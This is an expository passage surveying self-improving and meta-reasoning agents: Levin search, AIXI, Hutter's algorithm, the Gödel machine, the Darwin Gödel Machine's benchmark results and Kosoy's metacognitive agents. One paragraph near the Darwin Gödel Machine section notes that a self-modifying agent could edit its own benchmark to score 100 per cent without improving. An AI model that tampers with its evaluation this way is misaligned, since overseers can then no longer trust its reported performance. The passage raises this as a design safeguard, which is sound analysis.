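Valentin Turchin, who discovered the same equations independently, built a broader theory around them. His supercompiler runs a program with some of its inputs left unknown, maps the states the program could pass through, and turns the map into a new program. In one example from *Program transformation with metasystem transitions* (Turchin, 1993), a program changes every "a" in a string to "b", then goes through the string again to change every "b" to "c". The supercompiler produces a program that changes "a" to "c" in a single pass.

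Glück and Sørensen describe three tasks of this kind, which they call metacomputation: specialising a program, merging several programs into one, and inverting a program so that it finds the input for a given output.

The supercompiler failed on a version of the two-pass program that built up its result in a variable. Turchin worked around this by putting an interpreter between the supercompiler and the program. The supercompiler could then work on whole histories of the program's computation, and the two passes merged. He did this derivation by hand, because his supercompiler could not yet work with such an interpreter.

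Turchin called the addition of a controlling level a metasystem transition, and thought it explained much more than programming. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which he wrote with Cliff Joslyn, describes a sequence in which control of position is movement, control of movement is simple reflex, and so on up to human thinking and culture. He concluded that an intelligent machine must be able to make these transitions repeatedly.

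The string example shows that an extra level can help. The argument for the general thesis is much weaker, because the definition fits so many things. Turchin and Joslyn also count the introduction of Fortran and the formation of an army from conscripts as adding a level, so adding a level is clearly not enough for intelligence, and such examples can't show that it is necessary. Results in practice are also mixed. Williams and Perugini report that newer tools for implementing programming languages have revived interest in partial evaluation, but Klimov (2022), in *Why...not widely used in practice?*, was still asking why such methods had not been widely adopted.

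### Levin search

Specialisation starts with a working program. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to find a program without starting from an existing one, provided that answers are easy to check. Factoring a large number is one such problem, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

The method tries every possible program but gives short ones more time:

1. In phase i, run each program of length L, up to i bits, for 2<sup>i−L</sup> steps.
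2. Check anything a program outputs, and stop if it is a correct answer.
3. Otherwise, move on to phase i + 1, which doubles every program's time.

A program of L bits gets a share 2<sup>−L</sup> of each phase. If no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2<sup>i</sup> steps.

Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It first has enough time to finish in phase 20, when it is allowed 1,024 steps. That phase takes about a million steps at most, and all the earlier phases together take about another million. In general, if the program found is L bits long, the search takes roughly 2<sup>L</sup> times as many steps as running that program.

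| Length of program | Steps the program needs | Approximate steps for the search |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 20 bits | 1 | 1 million |
| 20 bits | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 50 bits | 1,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |

At a billion steps per second, the last search would take about 36 years.

The factor 2<sup>L</sup> depends on the program, not on the size of the problem. If the fastest program for factoring numbers is 50 bits long, Levin search is slower by a factor of 2<sup>50</sup> whether the numbers have 10 digits or 10,000. Levin search therefore matches the best program to within a constant factor on any problem with quickly checkable answers, even if nobody knows what that program is.

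Levin search is a form of meta-computation, since it searches for programs, but it involves no meta-reasoning. It follows a fixed schedule and never estimates whether a program is promising. So if an agent counts as efficient whenever its running time grows at the optimal rate, the strong reading of the efficiency claim is false for these problems. But a bounded agent can't ignore a constant factor of 2<sup>50</sup>, and reducing that factor might require analysis.

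One way to reduce the search time is to reuse earlier solutions. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) works through a series of problems and spends half its time on programs that start from its latest solution. If a new problem needs 50 bits of code and the latest solution already contains 40 of them, the search only has to find the other 10, which takes a couple of million steps instead of 10<sup>18</sup>. If the old code is no use, the search takes longer by only a small factor.

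### AIXI

Levin search can run a bad program and discard it. An agent with a single life can't test a lifelong policy this way, because the test would use up its life, so it has to predict how well the policy would do.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that makes such predictions perfectly. It combines Solomonoff induction with planning. At each step, AIXI:

1. gives a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup> to every program of L bits that could be the environment and fits everything it has observed so far;
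2. works out the plan with the highest average reward under these weights, up to some horizon;
3. takes the first action of that plan, observes the result and starts again.

For example, suppose only two programs fit what the agent has seen. Under a 10-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Under a 12-bit program, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 5. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If this is the last step, AIXI pulls the right lever because its expected reward is 1, compared with 0.8 for the left, although the right lever will probably give 0.

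No computer can run AIXI. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a real agent built to AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act. They also note that AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives more weight to simpler environments.

AIXI is therefore a counterexample to the generality claim for anyone who accepts that measure and counts an agent that nobody could build. It never chooses which computations to perform, because it performs all of them, and it has no separate process for learning to learn.

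The weak point in this counterexample is that AIXI computes outside the world it acts in, while a real agent's code sits on a machine that other people can access. Orseau and Ring observe that AIXI can't predict, even in principle, that humans will update its code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so two copies of it can cooperate in a game where, under standard theory, each should betray the other.

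This gives an agent a reason to model itself even when computing power is not scarce. It does not establish the generality claim, however, because an agent could predict its own actions without choosing among its own computations.

Hutter also defined AIXI(t,l), a version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and the agent takes the action from the program with the highest estimate. To prevent programs from being selected because they overestimate their reward, the agent first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only programs proven never to do so.

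*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) explains that the time for each action is proportional to t · 2<sup>l</sup>. If l is 100, there may be about 10<sup>30</sup> programs to run. A machine that could run 10<sup>18</sup> of them a second would need 40,000 years to choose one action.

### The fastest algorithm for every well-defined problem

Levin search pays for every bad program it runs. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids most of this waste by searching for proofs about programs. The user supplies a precise definition of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. The algorithm then does three things at once:

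- It spends 10 per cent of its time going through all possible proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program solves the problem within some time limit, the program and its limit go on a list.
- It spends another 10 per cent calculating what the limits on the list come to for the present input.
- It spends the other 80 per cent running the program with the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes.

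Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, and t<sub>p</sub>(x) a provable limit on its running time for input x. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

```
5 · t_p(x)  +  d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x))  +  c_p

d_p  =  40 · 2^(length of p + length of t_p)
c_p  =  40 · 2^(length of the proof + 1) · O((length of the proof)²)
```

where lengths are in bits and O hides a further constant. The 5 comes from the third process. Restarting with doubled limits can take up to four times as long as running the right program once, and the process gets only 80 per cent of the time, so the total is 4/0.8 = 5.

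For example, the ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> steps. If an undiscovered method could be proved to take only n<sup>2</sup> log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would already run within five times that limit on large enough matrices, apart from the smaller added terms.

The catch is that the matrices have to be "large enough". If the shortest proof takes 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, which is extremely short for a proof about a program, then c<sub>p</sub> is more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps. This constant doesn't affect the growth rate, because it doesn't grow with the matrices, but no computer could ever finish that many steps. Schmidhuber remarks in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants above 2<sup>500</sup> make no sense within this universe.

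Hutter acknowledges the problem. The algorithm can save its place in the list of proofs so that it has to do this search only once, and a cleverer theorem prover could shorten the search. But a cleverer prover would have to choose which proofs to try, and Hutter's theorem doesn't show how to choose them.

### Can analysis bring endless gains?

Hutter's guarantee seems to conflict with the speed-up theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967. The theorem says that for any computable speed-up, even one that turns a billion steps into 30, some problem has no fastest program. For every program that solves the problem, another solves it with at least that speed-up on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, and so on without end.

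It would be easy to conclude that an agent can always gain by analysing its programs further. There are several reasons why this doesn't follow:

- The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that ordinary problems are like this. Any program that adds up a list of numbers has to read the list, for example, which limits how fast it can be.
- The faster programs exist, but no general procedure can produce the whole sequence of them.
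- Each speed-up may fail on finitely many inputs, and these could include every input small enough to matter.
- The programs in the sequence get longer, so only finitely many of them fit on a machine with limited memory.

The theorem does not apply to Hutter's algorithm because the algorithm is compared only with programs that have proofs of correctness and of their running time. None of these programs can be much more than five times faster than his algorithm on large inputs, if the program's time limit is tight and quick to calculate. A real agent could still gain a lot, since its programs may be very far from the best.

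### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithm never changes its own schedule or its way of searching for proofs. Schmidhuber proposed a machine that could rewrite every part of its software, and named it after Kurt Gödel, whose theorems rely on statements that refer to themselves. It starts with:

- a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program;
- a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which defines what the machine should maximise;
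- a proof searcher, which shares out its time among proof-writing programs in the same way as Levin search.

The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

```
expected utility of making this rewrite now
      >  expected utility of leaving the software as it is
```

When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too.

Leaving the software as it is means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes every rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would bring the machine 110 units of reward in total, but it can expect 115 if it keeps searching. As long as its axioms are sound, it can't prove that the rewrite is better, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in the sense that, given the utility function and consistent axioms, making it is better than waiting for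 another. The result need not be the best program the hardware could run.

The proof must also account for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites. Schmidhuber argues that this avoids the regress by collapsing every meta level into one. The machine's designer still has to supply the initial searcher.

The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly, because it only needs to know which is higher. Doubling the speed of a routine it will use for years is probably worth the moment it takes to change the code. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine that runs out of food at 8 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should set off now without first working out the best route.

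In another of his examples, the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. Although the machine is designed entirely around reasoning about its own code, it could then prove that it would do better without that ability and delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### What the machine can't prove

The main objection to the Gödel machine is that it may never find a useful proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these could be statements that a particular rewrite is good. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

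Schmidhuber replies that the machine ignores improvements it can't prove useful, and that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many cases while the machine runs for only a limited time. He adds that if there is no proof that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either".

That last reply is unconvincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but could never prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code with a language model. The tool may help the model or confuse it, and nobody can derive which from axioms.

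Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty, since the axioms can include probability theory and the proof can be about expected utility. But someone then has to write axioms that imply the tool will probably help.

A different objection is that a system has trouble proving that its successor is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set of axioms of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Suppose the machine is about to hand over to a successor that will act on whatever it proves from the same axioms. A proof that everything the successor proves is true would also prove the axioms consistent, so the machine can't derive one from those axioms. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

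Hutter describes a similar limitation in his algorithm, which Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him. The algorithm solves the user's problem, but the proof system it searches can't prove this, so the algorithm would never put a copy of itself on its list of correct programs.

Schmidhuber's answer to worries about later rewrites is that the machine makes a change only if it has proved the change useful with all its consequences. This protects it from bad successors, but doesn't show that it could ever approve a good one. There are partial ways round the obstacle:

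- Some rewrites only make a routine faster and leave its output the same. These should be easier to justify because they don't introduce any new reasoning that the machine has to trust.
- The successor could use weaker axioms, which the present ones can prove consistent. Each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before.
- Schmidhuber suggests that a machine whose theorems are only probably true would avoid some of these problems, though he only sketches how it would work.

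Orseau and Ring add that the Gödel machine, like AIXI, can't predict that someone else will change its code. At most, its designers could set up a procedure for outsiders to submit new code with a proof that it is better.

### Testing rewrites instead of proving them

A machine can avoid all these difficulties by trying a rewrite and keeping it if the results are good. Schmidhuber had done this in the 1990s with programs that undid changes to themselves unless rewards came faster afterwards. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version of the Gödel machine was not feasible until agents based on large language models became available.

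The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent of this kind. It consists of a language model and the Python code that tells the model how to work and gives it tools. Only the Python code can change. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files, and then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
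2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results, propose an improvement, and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The benchmarks were SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved.

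| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

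The agents wrote themselves better editing tools, and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent temporarily lowered the score, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would not have found that agent.

The Polyglot results show a weakness of testing. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but by 16.5 points on the whole benchmark. When a search picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, some win partly by luck. A proof would not have this problem. However, the gains with models and on benchmarks that played no part in the search show that much of the improvement was real.

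The most important test of the claim that working on one's own code helps is a comparison with a version in which the first agent made all the changes. That version improved early on but soon levelled off, which suggests that the evolved agents were better at improving agents as well as at the programming tasks. This supports the claim for one kind of agent, although making several attempts at each task also uses more computation. Zhang and colleagues report that a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive.

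People had fixed much of the system by hand. The language models' weights never changed, and the agents could not alter the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The machine rewrote its object level, but Zhang and colleagues set fixed rules for which agents got more computation for testing. On SWE-bench, each agent first faced 10 tasks, then 50 more if it passed, and another 140 only if it had solved over 40 per cent and ranked among the top two.

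The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes newer systems that change some of these parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, since an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task instead of between rounds of testing. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience with one another.

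The systems closest to Schmidhuber's idea are Gödel Agent and the 2026 project Hyperagents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that in both, the procedure for modifying the agent can itself be modified, and that this has improved performance in more than one domain.

As agents gain control over more of their own code, preventing them from altering the tests used to evaluate them becomes more important. An agent that could edit its own benchmark could score 100 per cent without getting any better at programming. The Gödel machine guards against this by adopting a new utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one. A system that relies on testing has no such proof, so its designers have to prevent it from changing the test.

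## Theory: agents that form beliefs about computations

A Gödel machine changes its code only after finding a proof that the change is useful, while a Darwin Gödel Machine keeps versions of itself that do well in tests. An agent could instead assign probabilities to what programs will output, revise them whenever it runs a program, and act on them in the meantime. People do something similar when they suspect a restaurant bill is too high before adding it up, as do mathematicians when they bet on a conjecture.

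Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so it doesn't allow for beliefs about computations. In 2019 Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who both work on the theory of agents, debated online whether an intelligent agent needs such beliefs. The debate led Kosoy to a model of an agent that learns about programs and the world together. Much of the model is still a sketch.

### Learning before observing

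Demski compared reasoning to prediction. Although an agent that ultimately cares about reward could judge its strategies by reward alone, prediction gives it much more feedback and lets it learn a lot by watching before it acts. Demski thinks reasoning can help in a similar way before the agent has even watched, because the agent can get feedback by making up mathematical puzzles and solving them.

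Demski uses chess as an example. Once an agent understands the rules, thinking time should limit its play more than the number of games it has played. If an agent quickly becomes good at a game that requires a lot of reasoning, he suspects that it is learning from imagined games, whatever its design.

He saw a weakness in the argument himself. A learner that judges strategies only by reward might find a strategy that makes predictions internally. Building prediction into the agent would then only give it a better prior over strategies, and the same could be true of reasoning. He also admitted that he had no precise conjecture.

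Kosoy asked what measurable advantage the puzzles would bring. She prefers to specify what a good agent achieves, usually as a bound on its regret, because people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work inside. Such bounds concern only reward, but prediction still has a clear role because the algorithms she uses to prove them build models of the environment. She knew of no similar result for logic. She also doubted the value of proving theorems about programs too slow to run, and expected a simpler learner without formal logic to do as well.

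Demski answered that the agent could test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then apply the successful ones to programs it can't. Kosoy thought this idea had merit and that a design she had recently developed could capture it without formal logic.

### A learner connected to a computer

She called the design Turing reinforcement learning, and described it at the time as half-baked. It is a reinforcement learning agent with a computer attached. The agent can ask the computer to run any program for a limited time, and its prior already includes the fact that the answers will be consistent. It can then consider hypotheses such as "the tide in this harbour follows program P", which describe one part of the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

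In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides in advance which hypotheses the agent will consider, and this largely determines how the agent uses its computing power. Kosoy's agent decides which programs to run and when, so it uses meta-reasoning as well as meta-computation.

Her main example shows how such an agent could benefit from reasoning ahead of time. The numbers here are invented. Every day, a game shows the agent a new number and gives it ten seconds to choose left or right. A correct choice earns 1, and the game then reveals the answer. Two programs calculate the correct choice for every number:

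- P1 is 20 bits long and takes an hour to run.
- P2 is 500 bits long and takes a second to run.

At first the agent knows nothing about either program. Each day's answer rules out about half of the wrong programs, so identifying a program takes roughly as many days as the program has bits. After about 20 days the agent knows that the game follows P1. This doesn't help it play, because P1 takes far longer than ten seconds to run. Learning from the game alone that it follows P2 would take about 500 days.

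But once the agent knows about P1, it can run P1 in its spare time on numbers it makes up and look for a faster program that gives the same answers. Each run takes an hour and rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. About 500 runs, or 21 days, are enough to single out P2.

| What the agent learns | Days before it can play well | Expected reward over 1,000 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| The game follows P1 | Never | 500 |
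| The game follows P2 | 500 | 750 |
| The game follows P1, and P1 equals P2 | 41 | 980 |

The last agent has replaced 480 days of observation with 500 hours of computing. Kosoy thinks this could become a precise requirement for agents. If H is a hypothesis about the world and M is a purely mathematical hypothesis, such as "P1 equals P2", the agent should be able to exploit the two together once it has

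```
enough observations of the world,  relative to the complexity of H
enough runs of programs,           relative to the complexity of M
```

She has not proved that any design meets this requirement.

The example counts runs of P1 but not the work of finding P2, which is the hardest part. There are 2<sup>500</sup> programs of 500 bits, so the agent can't check them one at a time. It needs a family of programs with enough structure to search quickly. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy pointed out that a fast search is possible in other cases. For example, the number of Markov decision processes with n states grows exponentially with n, but efficient algorithms can still find the right one.

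The agent's 500 runs also wouldn't prove that P1 and P2 always agree. Hutter's algorithm would wait for a proof before relying on P2, while Kosoy's agent could start using P2 once it had good evidence that they agree.

An agent whose designer gave it P2 at the start would earn 1,000 and need no beliefs about programs. Kosoy's design has an advantage when nobody has prepared the agent for the game, observations arrive slowly, and computing time is plentiful.

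### Two interfaces and a quoted prior

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, renames the design the "metacognitive agent". She dropped "reinforcement learning" because the term implies that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The agent acts on the world and observes it through an external interface, and runs programs and observes their outputs through an internal interface.

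The agent's beliefs about programs are beliefs about which complete list of their outputs is correct. Suppose there are only three programs, A, B and C, and each outputs 0 or 1. Then there are eight possible lists, and one is correct. If the agent learns that A and B give the same output, four lists remain. If it then runs A and gets 1, it knows that B would also output 1, which is useful if B takes a year to run. The agent's beliefs about programs can also affect its beliefs about the world. If B calculates whether a bridge will hold, the agent learns something about the bridge by running A.

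Kosoy requires the lists to meet only weak consistency conditions, not every law of logic, because conditions strong enough to single out the correct list would make learning intractable.

No computable hypothesis can describe the outputs of all programs correctly, so any hypothesis the agent can use will be incomplete. To allow for this, Kosoy uses a theory she calls infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions (a credal set). The hypothesis "A and B agree" is the set of all distributions in which A and B agree, whatever they imply about C. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. A bet that pays 1 if A and B agree is therefore worth 1, while a bet that pays 1 if C outputs 1 is worth nothing, because the set includes distributions in which C always outputs 0. Kosoy told Petillo that she arrived at the theory by thinking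 about uncertainty in logic, though it applies to any environment too complicated for the agent to simulate.

The agent can also put its beliefs about the world "inside quotation" by believing that the world behaves as a program W implies. W defines how likely every possible course of events is, and the agent can hold this belief even though it has worked out very few of W's implications. Similarly, someone can believe that they owe exactly what the tax code requires before doing the work of calculating the amount.

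This moves the agent's uncertainty from the world to programs. If the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly and is uncertain only about what programs do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that even "the world is a sample from the Solomonoff prior" is a simple hypothesis in this form, although no computer could work out all its consequences.

### Learning from queries and counterexamples

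The agent still needs a practical way to learn how programs behave. Kosoy's starting point is research on finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states that read their input one symbol at a time. Researchers have proved that a learner can identify an unknown automaton with a number of questions that grows only polynomially with its number of states. The learner must be able to ask two kinds of question:

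- What does the automaton output for this input?
- Is this guess about the automaton correct, and if not, for which input does it fail?

Suppose the automaton reads a string of a's and outputs 1 if the number of letters is a multiple of three, and 0 otherwise. The learner tries strings of zero, one and two letters and gets 1, 0 and 0. It guesses that only the empty string gives 1, and receives the counterexample "aaa". It then guesses a cycle of three states, which is correct.

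A metacognitive agent can get a program's output by running it, but it has nobody to ask for a counterexample to its guess. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two substitutes. If the agent cares about programs from a known distribution, it can test its guess on a random sample. A guess that is wrong on 1 per cent of programs has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 tests. If the agent has to predict one output after another, it can use its guess until a prediction fails, which provides a counterexample. The total number of mistakes then also has a polynomial limit.

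Kosoy hopes to extend this method to planning. A hypothesis about programs might give the agent a simplified version of its prior about the world, for which it can find the best plan. If that plan does worse under the full prior than under the simplified one, the hypothesis is wrong, and the agent could look for a counterexample. She poses this as an open question and assumes, without proof, that there is some way to produce one.

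Counting states is also a problem, because an automaton with a short description can have a very large number of states. A single automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s repeats every 20 symbols needs more than a million states, because it has to store 20 symbols. Twenty automata can together make the same check with a few dozen states each, if each one checks a single position in the cycle.

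*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) studies a language for building large automata from small parts like these. A string machine can also build other string machines while it runs, which lets it model computations that need more than a fixed amount of memory. The paper proves that such machines run in polynomial time under certain conditions. Its results apply only to machines without randomness and cover the time needed to run a machine, not to learn one. Kosoy's goal, not yet achieved, is for the number of queries needed to learn a string machine to grow with the length of its description.

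### A fair standard for regret

Suppose that in each round the agent bets on whether program X will output 0 or 1 for a new input, and a correct bet pays 1. The agent's regret depends on what it could have been expected to know. Kosoy compares three standards:

- **Ignoring mathematics.** The agent only has to match the best policy that never runs a program.
- **Logical omniscience.** The agent has to match a policy that knows every output in advance.
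- **Metacognitive regret.** The agent has to match a policy that knows which of the agent's hypotheses about programs is true, but still has to run programs to find out anything the hypothesis leaves open.

The figures below are invented and assume that the outputs of X look like coin tosses to anyone who hasn't run it. Each figure is the average reward per round that the agent has to match.

| Situation | Ignoring mathematics | Metacognitive regret | Logical omniscience |
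|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Running X costs 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Running X takes a century | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Running X takes a century, but X always agrees with Y, which costs 0.1 to run | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

An agent that always guesses has no regret if the standard ignores mathematics, even though it could earn 0.4 more per round in two of the three situations. If the standard assumes omniscience, even the best possible agent loses 0.5 per round forever in the second situation. Kosoy observes that requiring low regret by this standard leads to agents like AIXI, which no computer can run. Low metacognitive regret requires more than guessing, but nothing impossible. In the last situation, the agent must discover that X and Y agree, and its average regret per round should then fall towards zero.

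Kosoy argues that ordinary regret can't easily replace metacognitive regret. Ordinary infra-Bayesian hypotheses could in principle reproduce metacognitive regret, but their form would be so peculiar that nobody would think of them without starting from metacognitive agents.

Metacognitive regret still measures only what an agent achieves. A program with the fixed rule "always run Y" would have no regret in the last situation, even though it has no beliefs about X or Y. So a proof that Kosoy's design achieves low regret would not show that an agent needs such beliefs.

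### Mistakes the agent can't undo

Most regret bounds assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Suppose instead that it must choose between two doors that will lock behind it. One room gives a reward of 1 every day forever, the other gives nothing, and the agent can't tell from outside which is which. Whatever rule the agent uses, it is likely to pick the wrong room in at least one of the two possible worlds. Its regret then grows by 1 every day, so no learner can guarantee low regret in both worlds.

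The agent can still follow its prior and choose the door more likely to be good. But in larger problems with irreversible mistakes, or "traps", even finding a near-optimal plan under the prior is NP-hard. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this is true even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

Metacognitive agents are meant to help with this difficulty of calculation. Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can make mistakes about programs and learn from them, much as a pilot can crash in a simulator. In a simplified model, she sketches how it would then plan:

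1. The agent starts with a prior for which it can quickly calculate how likely each observation is after any history.
2. It treats these calculations as programs and looks for a simpler description of their results. This might be a small automaton that lists the actions in each situation that are safe in the long run.
3. It uses the simpler description to plan, and explores the world within the limits of what is safe.
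4. As it observes more, it looks for simpler descriptions of its updated beliefs.

Kosoy calls the resulting guarantee "opportunistic". The agent's prior might be too complicated to simplify at first, but if its updated beliefs ever have a helpful simple description, the agent can use it.

No amount of computing would reveal which of the two doors is better, and if the agent's prior is wrong about what is safe, its simulations will give wrong answers too. The assumption that running programs is harmless also fails when the world changes while the agent thinks, as happened to the agent that was carried off by the wind while planning.

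Kosoy has also proposed that an agent start with a few actions known to be safe and explore those to discover more. The agent would then aim to match the best policy that uses only actions whose safety it could discover this way. The principle is to be optimistic about what is easy to find out and pessimistic about what is hard to find out.

### Recursive meta-learning

The insect learner kept using its insect prior when it had to predict the lengths of snakes. A better learner would realise that it was measuring snakes and switch to a prior suited to them. Kosoy's definition of recursive meta-learning, which she first presented in 2023, requires an agent to do this repeatedly:

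- Every hypothesis comes with a prior for further learning. "These are snakes", for example, comes with a prior about the lengths of snakes.
- The agent can represent this prior as the output of a program.
- From the program, the agent can form a new hypothesis, "the belief that this program outputs is true", without having to know what the belief is.
- The new hypothesis is among those the agent can learn, and is not much more complex than the one it came from.
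- The agent has low regret both for its original set of hypotheses and for learning with each of the attached priors.

An agent that meets these conditions can learn a fact and also learn to use it to learn faster. The new hypotheses have their own priors, so the process can continue.

The new hypothesis is circular, because the belief may concern the very program that outputs it. Suppose q outputs either 0 or 1, and p outputs a belief about q. If q outputs 1, p outputs the belief that q has a 40 per cent chance of outputting 1. If q outputs 0, p's belief puts that chance at 80 per cent. An agent that trusts p and gives probability x to q outputting 1 must satisfy

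```
x  =  0.4x + 0.8(1 − x)        so  x = 4/7, or about 0.57
```

This is a fixed point, since averaging p's possible beliefs with these probabilities returns the same probability. A fixed point might not exist if the agent had to be certain. For example, if p's belief were always the opposite of what q does, neither 0 nor 1 would work, but 0.5 would.

Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one consistent distribution always exists. The consistent distributions form a credal set, so the agent can treat "this program outputs a true belief" like any other hypothesis.

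This argument shows that the definition makes sense, but not that any agent satisfies it. The definition also doesn't guarantee much improvement over many levels. Kosoy allows the complexity of each new hypothesis to be a slowly growing function, such as a polynomial, of the previous one's complexity. If the function squares the complexity, it goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and the agent would soon need an impractical amount of experience to learn the next hypothesis. If the function adds 5 instead, three levels raise the complexity from 10 to only 25.

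The definition is also narrower than Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that can rewrite all its software. The agent's basic learning algorithm can stay the same while its priors improve.

### Whether mathematics runs out of structure

Kosoy conjectures that an agent learning about programs will never reach a point where it has found every useful pattern and has only isolated facts left to memorise. The halting problem shows that no algorithm can predict every program, but this doesn't prove the conjecture, because the unpredictable part might contain no useful patterns.

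She first asked whether a fixed algorithm could determine the result of every computation, given an endless string of random bits. Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, seemed to provide such a string, because its digits are random and an algorithm could use them to work out which programs halt. She later noticed that this method is guaranteed to finish only if the digits are correct, and concluded that she probably needed to reformulate the question.

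Her later version starts with a class of hypotheses about programs, such as those that automata can express. A hypothesis counts as true if the actual outputs look like a random sample from one of the distributions it allows. Her first two attempts to state the conjecture failed:

1. **Every true hypothesis has a true refinement that contains at least one more bit of information.** This is correct but uninteresting, because anyone can add a single fact, such as the output of program number 7,412.
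2. **Every true hypothesis has a true refinement that contains infinitely many more bits.** This fails to exclude memorising too. Infinitely many programs have the form "if program 7,412 outputs 0, output 0; otherwise do something else". A hypothesis that already captures simple relations between programs would predict all of these once it included the output of program 7,412.

The current version requires a refinement that the agent could not reach by adding any finite number of observed outputs to its present hypothesis. This excludes the many consequences of a single memorised fact.

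An ordinary sequence of bits can illustrate the kind of structure she has in mind. Suppose all the odd-numbered bits are the same, bits 2, 6, 10 and so on are the same, bits 4, 12, 20 and so on are the same, and the pattern continues. Each rule is simple, and an agent that knows the first two can predict three quarters of the sequence. If no program can calculate each group's value, there will always be another rule to discover, and no finite list of observed bits can replace a rule.

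Kosoy thinks mathematics very likely meets this condition, but hasn't proved it. Even if it does, a particular agent may not benefit enough from further patterns to justify the resources needed to find them. The mail-sorting machine, for example, would gain nothing from knowing them.

### What researchers have proved since 2024

Most of the theory of metacognitive agents has not yet been proved. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), Kosoy listed these agents among the topics that students might explain in more detail or more rigorously, but the programme didn't run that year for lack of funding. An undated funding request from her research group, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists metacognitive agents as one of the group's three main areas of work and still describes a formal account of meta-learning and self-improvement as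 something the theory would lead to.

There has been more progress on learning with incomplete hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that faces a version of the bandit problem. The true hypothesis only limits what each slot machine, or arm, can produce, and within those limits an adversary chooses the probabilities of the outcomes. The learner's regret over T rounds is

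```
R_T  =  T · V*  −  E[ total reward over T rounds ]
```

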